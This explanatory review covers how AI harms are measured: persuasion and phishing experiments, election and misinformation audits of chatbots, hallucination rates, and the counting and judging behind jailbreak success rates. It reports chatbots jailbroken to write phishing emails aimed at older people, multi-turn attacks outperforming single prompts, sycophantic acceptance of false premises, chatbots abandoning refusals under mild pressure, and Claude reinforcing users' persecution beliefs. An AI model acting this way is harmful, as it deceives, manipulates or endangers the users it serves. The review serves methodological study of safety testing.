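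Readers are unlikely to notice the false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

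The same experiments compared models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The models changed opinions more than any of the human groups did. But their lead over debaters who had practised against them disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length. A limit on reply length can therefore change a model's efficacy, just as it changed hallucination rates in Phare.

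*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants saw a short warning before a model tried to persuade them. If a warning gives some protection, a model's measured efficacy at persuasion in any experiment depends partly on what the participants knew beforehand.

### Opinions, actions and time

A change of opinion does not reliably lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK and asked them to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

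The setups that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Arguing with information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. With so few setups and only small differences in signing between strategies, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, the opinion results would have been a poor guide to which strategy got the most signatures.

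One explanation is that the effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A test that measures only changes in opinion would miss a model that is good at getting supporters to act.

Most of the effect on opinions also fades. In the 2025 political experiments, 36 to 42 percent of it remained after a month. In a follow-up with the same participants five to ten months after the comparison of models with debaters, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In an experiment on giving to Save the Children, people who talked to a model donated 21 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than the control group, but about four and a half months later the conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation. Fading matters less for scams, because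 a scam needs to work only once.

### Clicks on AI-written scams

Spam tests usually stop once the model has written or refused to write a message. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested how well such messages work by sending AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters, whose investigation Carrier Management (2025) republished. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and anyone who clicked the link saw a page explaining the study.

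Twelve people clicked, which is 11 percent of the volunteers but 4.5 percent when divided by the 268 emails. As with attack success rates, the result depends on whether one counts people or attempts. A click also doesn't mean the person would have entered a password or sent money.

According to MediaPost, the reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. The click rate therefore describes selected emails, not a chatbot's typical output, although a criminal might also select emails this way. On the other hand, the volunteers knew they were taking part in a study about emails and may have been more careful than usual.

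The volunteers received no human-written emails for comparison, so the trial cannot show whether AI made the scam more effective. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding et al., 2026) reports a trial with 101 participants that included such comparisons. Personalised emails produced entirely by AI had a click rate of 54 percent, the same as emails by human experts, while control emails had a rate of 12 percent. If the groups were of equal size, each had only about 25 people, so the true rates for AI and expert emails could easily differ by 10 or 20 points. The gap between 54 and 12 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

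The older volunteers' 11 percent is close to the 12 percent for control emails in that trial. But the people and the emails were different, and nobody knows how many of the older volunteers would have clicked on an ordinary message, so the similar rates do not mean that the AI-written emails were ineffective.

The trial with older volunteers is also too small to rank the chatbots. Of the 91 emails from Meta's AI, 8 drew clicks, while none of the 33 from GPT did. Even if GPT's emails were as effective as Meta's, 33 of them would draw no clicks about 5 percent of the time. The trial used only nine different emails, so one unusually tempting offer could also account for much of a chatbot's result.

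## Audits and observation of chatbots in use

Experiments with volunteers can measure how a chatbot affects people, but the researchers choose the subject and write the model's instructions. Audits and observation come closer to ordinary use. In an outside audit, researchers put realistic questions to a live product, including any system prompt, search tool and filters the company has added. In observation, someone with access to real conversations counts how many contain hallucination or manipulation. An audit measures how often the answers to chosen questions are wrong, but not how often people ask those questions. Observation can measure both, but usually only the developer has that access.

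### Voting questions before the US midterms

Before the US elections of 3 November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put voters' questions to seven AI products. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9 percent of answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. The other four (Perplexity and three Google products) averaged about 7 percent, assuming every product answered the same number of these questions.

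When the testers asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusted the answer could have lost the chance to register. IFPG found that 5.9 percent of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter.

Anthropic's spokesperson told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active, because IFPG ran part of the test through the API, the interface other software uses to send prompts to a model. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and website answers and found them comparable. The objection is plausible in principle, since SPLX's safety score for GPT-5 rose by more than 40 points when SPLX added a system prompt. IFPG's check addresses the objection directly, but it was internal, and its value depends on how many questions IFPG repeated. Microsoft said it had improved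 Copilot's answers about elections.

Other audits of election questions found much higher error rates. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research organisation, collected 2,400 responses, 400 from each model, using prompts adapted to ten US states. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) classes 29 percent of the responses to its generic English prompts as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12 percent as able to mislead voters. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that the think tank Demos put 75 questions about Scotland's 2026 election to five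 services and found errors in 34.1 percent of responses.

| Audit | What counts as a failure | Share of answers (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFPG, all questions | A clear factual error | 5.1 |
| IFPG, all questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9 |
| IFPG, voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9 |
| ISD, generic English prompts | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated information | 29 |
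| Demos, Scottish election | A factual error | 34.1 |
| Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36 |
| Forum AI, elections | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90 |

Much of this range probably comes from differing definitions of an error. Forum AI's rate for the same subject rises from 36 to 90 percent when problems with bias and sources are also counted. Longer answers are also more likely to fail when a single error fails the whole answer. An answer with 15 independent claims, each 97 percent likely to be right, has a 37 percent chance of containing an error. Error rates also depend on the questions asked. ChatGPT had errors in 46.2 percent of its responses about Scotland, including wrong election dates and invented candidates.

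NPR also ran a small test. Its reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five declined at first. The reporters then said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list that matched their politics, and every chatbot except Gemini supplied one. A test suite that sent only one prompt per test would have given all five a perfect score. The seriousness of this failure is debatable, because a list of candidates who support abortion rights, for example, can be accurate and is what the user asked for. But the companies had evidently trained their chatbots to decline, and four of the five stopped declining within two or three prompts.

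### False claims in three wordings

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audits chatbots by prompting them with false claims spreading online. It words each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a malicious user's request for material to spread. A standard audit of ten claims therefore gives each chatbot 30 prompts. NewsGuard records whether each response debunks the claim, repeats it, or does neither, which it calls a non-response.

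The wording makes a large difference. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, tested a French company's chatbot on ten false claims about the war in Iran. The table shows how often it repeated them:

| Wording | English | French |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Malicious | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
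| All prompts | 15 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The headline rate of 50 percent in English combines different failures. A false answer to a neutral question is a hallucination, and users who ask neutrally whether a rumour is true face the 10 percent rate. A false answer to a leading question is closer to the sycophancy that Phare tests, and writing a fake news story on request is help with manipulation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the mixture on the grounds that some real users have assumptions or bad intentions. That is a good reason to test all three wordings, but it doesn't justify weighting them equally.

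NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time in January 2026. By August, other NewsGuard audits covering particular languages and countries had found that leading chatbots spread pro-China claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English, and that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53 percent of the time.

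The best-known trend in these audits depends on how one treats abstention. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares two audits. The debunking rates below are what remains after subtracting the two published figures from 100:

| Response (percent) | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the claim | 18 | 35 |
| Non-response | 31 | 0 |
| Debunked the claim | 51 | 65 |

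In the July report of NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots both repeated and debunked more falsehoods than before, because they had gained web search and stopped declining to answer. The report's "fail rate" includes non-responses, and it fell from 49 to 35 percent. A score that adds one point for each debunking and subtracts one for each repeated falsehood barely changes, from 33 to 30.

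Results also vary widely from month to month. The chatbots repeated 20 percent of the claims in July 2025 and 35 percent in August, but they are unlikely to have become that much worse in a few weeks. NewsGuard uses new claims in each audit, and with only ten, a single claim that every chatbot repeats, however the prompt is worded, adds ten percentage points to the rate.

Results for one chatbot are even less certain. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude repeated pro-Russian claims in 3 of 20 responses to neutral and leading prompts, and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in 4 percent of responses to similar prompts. Three failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 38 percent. The citations are a reason to look further, but the sample is too small to show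 how much Claude had changed.

A joint test by NPR and NewsGuard in July 2026 compared chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise use, which most audits don't do. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 neutral or leading questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR put the same questions to search engines and counted a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often than the search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

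NPR's scoring was strict. To count as a debunking, a response had to begin with an accurate answer or a challenge to the premise, analyse the evidence correctly and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI's response attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The caveat that no official confirmation could be found came only in the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count this as a debunking. Another judge might have accepted the caveat, though many readers would have stopped before reaching it.

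Google objected that such queries are "rare" and do not represent normal use. The test can't measure how often a typical user sees state propaganda. Its rates apply to people who ask about a false story, and many people may ask in the week when it spreads.

### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how chatbots answer ordinary questions about the news. Journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that 45 percent of the 2,709 responses compared across countries had a significant problem and 81 percent had some problem.

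EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports significant problems in 45 percent of responses, but not all of these responses were false. Major accuracy problems, including hallucinated and outdated information, affected a fifth of responses, and serious sourcing problems affected a third. A true statement attributed to the wrong broadcaster fails this test, though it would pass one that checks only facts. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its responses, mostly because of poor sourcing.

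The BBC published an earlier version of the study in February 2025. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51 percent in that version to 37 percent in the full study, published in October 2025. Companies have updated their products many times since then, so the full study's rates describe older versions.

A newer audit found much better results with narrower questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same 2,100 multiple-choice questions, generated from BBC stories on the day of publication over two weeks in February 2026. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 95.6 percent of the time. But the multiple-choice questions did not test whether chatbots could cite facts properly, separate them from opinion or give context, all of which the EBU's journalists assessed. When the researchers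 asked for free-form answers, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percent.

Average accuracy was 79.3 percent for questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9 and 91.3 percent for the other five services. The chatbots read Hindi well but often failed to find the Hindi article and instead answered from an English source on the same subject. In one case, the Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 percent, but the chatbot found an English page that gave 10 to 12 percent and answered 10 percent.

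The researchers also inserted a small false detail into some of the US and Canadian questions. Four leading models had scored between 88 and 96 percent on the normal versions. With the false detail, Grok 4 got 70 percent right and GPT-5 got 19 percent. Noticing the error did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false details but answered 55 percent of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59 percent but often found the correct facts anyway.

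### Measurements on real traffic

Developers don't have to guess what people ask. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI tested its models on prompts representative of ChatGPT's production traffic, meaning what real users send. The models could search the web, and a grading model, also with web access, looked for factual errors in their answers. The table gives the results in percent:

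| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 |

These rates are far below the 49 percent that GPT-5 Instant, which also answers without long reasoning, got on SimpleQA's obscure questions. ChatGPT's users ask about all sorts of things, and the model can look up answers, so the production and benchmark rates aren't interchangeable. The production rates are more relevant to someone who asks everyday questions, but a historian who asks about minor painters may see a rate closer to the benchmark's.

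The production figures come from a model's grading. Human reviewers agreed with the grader 75 percent of the time on whether a claim was correct. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did. But with error rates as low as 5 percent, a modest number of grading mistakes could change a result considerably. The comparison between models is more reliable because the same grader judged them all.

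For manipulation, the closest equivalent is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic colleagues of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai. A Claude model classified the conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves the user with a distorted view of reality, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. The severe form appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs about reality (roughly 1,150 conversations), 1 in 2,100 for value judgments (roughly 700) and 1 in 6,000 for actions (roughly 250). Milder forms appeared in about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

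In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or passed judgment on the character of a partner it knew only from the user's account. In others, it wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, so an average over all conversations, including those about programming, understates the risk for people who ask for personal advice.

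DarkBench's 48 percent is hundreds of times higher, but its prompts were meant to provoke failures and its judge flagged much milder behaviour. The Claude study also classified conversations only by their potential for harm. The researchers could not see what users believed a month later, and a conversation that looks harmful may have had no effect. The controlled persuasion experiments can establish an effect, but not how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

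### Three kinds of test on the same applications

Scripted tests, attacks and ordinary use can rarely be compared directly, because different researchers study different products. NIST (2025) compared them in a pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which covered three applications: a travel planner, a guide to television series that must not reveal spoilers, and a meal planner that must respect dietary needs. In model testing, each application received a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a trip.

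Seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined these into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk:

| Test | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

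NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application with a different task. Within a column, the risk score varies with the kind of test. Red teaming gave the highest score for the travel planner, field testing for the television guide and model testing for the meal planner. The overall score in each column equals the highest of the three, so a good result on one kind of test could not offset a bad result on another.

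The travel planner comes closest to a hallucination test, since red teamers had to make it state false travel information with confidence. The five fixed prompts, including one about getting from Gaithersburg to Baltimore by public transport, revealed very little trouble. Ordinary users ran into considerably more, almost as much as the red teamers did. The meal planner's eight fixed prompts were harsher, asking for hamburgers suitable for someone with a nut allergy, then for a coeliac patient, and also "the more raw, the better". Few field testers are likely to have combined such demands, which may be why ordinary use looked safer.

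In field testing, annotators' labels and users' answers often produced different risk scores for the same application. The travel planner scored 3.06 from annotators' labels but 1.67 from users' answers, and the meal planner scored 3.56 and 2.03. Users may have missed errors, since a traveller who doesn't know a city can't tell that a route is wrong. But the two groups also answered different questions, and for the television guide the users' risk score was higher than the annotators', at 5.00 against 3.58.

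Before NIST calibrated their judgments, annotators recorded 185 violations of the applications' rules, 445 cases without a violation and 111 in which they could not tell. The pilot covered only three applications, so it cannot establish which kind of test is generally the strictest. It does show that an application can have few problems on a handful of fixed prompts and noticeably more in ordinary use.

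### Unnoticed errors and changing products

A developer who relies on complaints or ratings will miss errors that users don't recognise. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with greater disempowerment potential more favourably. A flattering answer can therefore harm someone and raise the satisfaction score. A grading model can find some of these errors, but it can use only the conversation and whatever it can look up. If a user describes a quarrel unfairly, neither the chatbot nor the grader has the other person's account.

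Outsiders cannot easily check such work because companies, for good privacy reasons, do not hand over the conversations. The companies therefore choose which period to study, which classifier to use and which results to publish. Auditors such as IFPG can estimate how often an answer might mislead a voter, but only the companies know how many voters asked. At IFPG's rate of 5.9 percent, a thousand such questions would produce about 59 potentially misleading answers, and a million would produce about 59,000.

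Products also change between audits, sometimes in response to an audit. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. A second test with the same questions would show an improvement even if the products handled every other false story as badly as before.

Audit results can also change because the web changes. In October 2026, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated a false accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas when NewsGuard asked about it. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a later test in which the chatbots cited professional fact-checkers. By then, the accusation had been widely debunked, so they had better sources to find. The later result is not evidence that they would handle a new fabricated story any better on the day it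 appears.

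## Re-analyses of how attempts are counted and answers judged

Counting attempts differently or using another judge can change a score even when the model, prompts and responses stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. They give the analogy of a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug but three-year survival for the old one. Enrolling more patients would not make that comparison fair.

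### One attempt or 392

The main example is a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2 13B Chat. The newer method had a success rate of 0.89 and the older one 0.31, and the newer method's developers concluded that it was more effective. But they generated 392 responses to each harmful request with the newer method and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while they generated only one final response with the older method. The first rate therefore measures roughly how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, and the second how often a single response is.

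The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.01 and k = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. A model that gives a harmful response to each prompt one time in a hundred would score about 99 out of 100 in a suite that tries each prompt once, but about 2 in a suite that tries each prompt 392 times and counts the prompt as failed if any attempt fails.

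The average success rate of a single attempt doesn't determine how many prompts will succeed at least once over repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 prompts to the model 49 times under each of many settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20 percent under most settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once rose as the settings made responses more random. Suppose that 20 of the 100 prompts always succeed and the rest never do. Both rates are then 20 percent. If instead every attempt at every prompt has a 20 percent chance of success, the single-attempt rate is still 20 percent, but almost every prompt succeeds at least once in 49 attempts.

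They also took 160 prompts from a large study of jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. For 83 percent of the prompts, the judge marked at least one response as harmful. In the original study, a single unaltered attempt succeeded 31 percent of the time on this model. The best jailbreak reached 88 percent with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and Llama 2 is an old model. It still suggests that much of the success of elaborate attacks comes from repeated attempts.

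*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, found that organisations differ in how many attempts they allow and which judges they use. It recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance.

### Single prompts and conversations

The formula assumes that every attempt is a fresh start with the same chance of success. In a conversation, an attacker can read each response and adapt. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from Cisco, tested 15 models both ways, with 2,006 single prompts for each model and 6,986 attacks within conversations in total. The table gives attack success rates in percent for some of the models:

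| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 |

Single-prompt attacks succeeded against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite at the fourth-highest rate of the 15 models, but attacks in conversations succeeded against it least often. GPT-5.4 looked nearly as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but attacks in conversations succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. A company whose customers hold long conversations could easily choose the wrong model if it looked only at the single-prompt results.

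Changes within a row are harder to interpret than differences within a column, where all the models faced the same kind of test. The first column is a share of prompts and the second is a share of attacks, with nearly five attacks in an average conversation, and the two tests seem to have used different material. GPT-5.4's ninefold increase therefore does not isolate the effect of conversation. Extra attempts alone also cannot explain why all three Nova models did better in conversations.

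Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. Conley and Chang also reused Cisco's pass and fail labels without rechecking them, and they don't say how many came from people and how many from software. Some of the reordering could therefore come from how the answers were judged.

### Prompts that break no rule

Equal numbers of attempts don't help if the prompts are wrong for the test. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 "harmful" prompts and found many that were harmless. The original researchers had written ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies' policies restrict. One prompt in the adult content category asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A model can answer that without violating any reasonable reading of the policies, but the original study counted an answer as a successful attack. In some categories, including this one, unaltered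 prompts were counted as successful 80 to 94 percent of the time.

They then checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several asked only whether the model could do something. One of the two acceptable prompts asked for help with a high volume of social media posts for a campaign, which another suite might have put under spam. Llama 3 asked for more details and wrote no posts. The original study had concluded that jailbreaks got past OpenAI's ban on political activities more than 80 percent of the time.

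Prompts can also differ in difficulty between categories. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. A model may score 100 for spam and 80 for hallucination only because the spam prompts were easier. Comparing categories makes more sense if the prompts come from real use, because the difference then shows which failure is more common in practice.

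### What a judge's errors do to a score

Two rates describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks as failures. The expected score, here an attack success rate, is

TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80 percent of each system's responses. The first system has an expected attack success rate of 0.46 and the second 0.60. These figures imply the following error rates:

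| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Expected rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First system | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Second system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

The second system looks much less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily. Testers who report only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, because that accuracy is 80 percent in both cases.

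False positives matter most when real failures are rare. If a system fails 2 percent of the time and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected measured failure rate is 6.7 percent, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged responses are acceptable. Missed failures lower the measured rate, and a judge that never flags anything gives every system a score of 100 out of 100.

In practice, judges' errors do differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining for a harmful response, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

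Judges also mistake hallucinated answers for harmful ones. Chouldechova and colleagues describe research in which common judges counted models' hallucinated responses to harmful requests as successful attacks. If the made-up instructions are useless, the model has given the attacker little help, and the response might fit better under hallucination than under misuse. Another judge flagged responses containing only a special marker, such as an end-of-text marker, until the researchers filtered those responses out.

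*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the responses that attacks produce. People labeled 6,642 responses from four models, all of which an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They considered only 1,437 (22 percent) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. One judge correctly classified 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered harmful requests and 58 percent of a larger Gemma model's.

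The sample was hard because the researchers left out every response the first judge had passed, including plain refusals that any judge should recognise. Accuracy over all responses would probably be much higher. But the attack success rate depends on the flagged responses, and the chance of a false success grows with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable responses and its errors are independent, the earlier formula gives a 98 percent chance of at least one false success in 392 attempts, even against a model that never fails. In one comparison in the paper, the method that relied on taking many samples had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

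### How well judges agree with people

Judges do best on short factual questions. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 99 percent of the answers checked. In one disagreement, the judge treated an answer containing "I don't know" as an abstention, while the annotators marked it wrong.

A grader can agree with human labels on most answers and still make one kind of error much more often than the other. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 95.3 percent of 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It missed 0.46 percent of the wrong answers but marked 8.5 percent of the correct ones wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. With those error rates, a model that was wrong 10 percent of the time would appear to be wrong 17.6 percent of the time.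 The overestimate could be larger for a careful model that often hedges.

Agreement varies more when the judge must decide whether a source supports a claim. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two annotators, who labelled separate samples of about 100 claims. One of the judges, GPT-5.2, agreed with the first annotator on 94.1 percent of claims and with the second, who was more lenient, on 82.4 percent. It flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, mostly because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

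*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared its judge with two annotators on 150 examples. Cohen's kappa was 0.80 with one annotator, 0.86 with the other, and 0.79 between the two annotators. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also one of the tested models, so the researchers checked whether it judged its own responses differently from GPT-5 nano's. Its agreement with people was similar for both models' responses.

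Agreement on manipulation is usually lower, both between models and people and among people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI responses, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and six annotators and 0.76 between pairs of annotators. *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026) had a model identify manipulation tactics in fraud victims' reports. Across 228 cases, the average kappa was 0.69 between the model and people and 0.68 between the two annotators. The annotators agreed least about tactics that exploit liking or a sense of obligation, with kappas just below 0.5.

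People disagree even more when they rate how manipulative a whole conversation is. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators rated 17 conversations from 1 to 5 and gave the same rating only 35.3 percent of the time. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.57 with the human ratings. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers looked for dark patterns in 24 pieces of AI-assisted writing. Their kappa was 0.63 for tone policing but only 0.11 for sycophancy. They marked sycophancy in almost every piece, and this lowers kappa because they would often have agreed by chance.

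The choice of judge also matters within a single test. For sycophancy in DarkBench, Kran and colleagues found a kappa of 0.27 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.57 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.73 for GPT-4o. On the harder examples in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 30 percent of the manipulative cues the judge reported were false alarms according to the human labels.

A judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other may be good enough to replace one of them. But when people disagree a lot, the score depends on whose standard the judge follows. Human labels for hallucination can also be open to dispute. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined cases in which two models and a dataset's original label did not all agree. They had no experience in the field, used their own definitions of hallucination and eventually discussed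 the cases while looking at the models' verdicts. The new labels are therefore not a fully independent check on the models, because the verdicts may have influenced them.

### From a response to a score

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined how software collects responses and extracts the answers to be judged, using eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models. On one multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 45.7 percent when a program searched its written response for the chosen option, and 86.6 percent when the program compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9 and 59.2 percent respectively, so which model ranked higher depended on the method.

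On one task, the program could read only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses. Both were correct, and the model scored 100 percent because the official scoring ignored unreadable responses. Counting all 1,000 gives a score of 0.2 percent. On another benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 percent because the program graded error messages. The test set a limit of five tokens per answer, but the service required a limit of at least 16. With a limit of 16, the model scored 81.4 percent. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the procedures, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

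These benchmarks mostly test knowledge of cybersecurity, and Berriche and colleagues did not check whether the same faults affect other subjects. In a red-team suite, error messages could raise a score, because they contain no phishing email and no false statement about a kettle, so a careless judge would pass them. A system that returned only error messages could then score 100 for both spam and hallucination.

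BenchRisk is an attempt to rate the reliability of benchmarks. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone choosing a model, along with 196 precautions. Experts estimated how serious each problem was and how much each precaution would help. A benchmark earns points for precautions such as limiting how often developers can run the test. All 26 had significant risks in at least one of five areas. Stanford AIMS Lab's results page, *BenchRisk*, omits the benchmarks' names and lists average scores from 0.115 to 0.706 out of 1.

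These scores depend on public documentation and expert opinion, so a low score could mean that a benchmark's developers took precautions but didn't describe them. The ratings are also somewhat subjective. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, with a kappa of 0.53. BenchRisk is more useful as a checklist than as a precise ranking.

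### Correcting for the judge

The standard repair starts with people labelling a sample of responses that the judge has also assessed. Comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of the judge's TPR and FPR. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then apply a correction that statisticians devised in 1978 for medical screening tests. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

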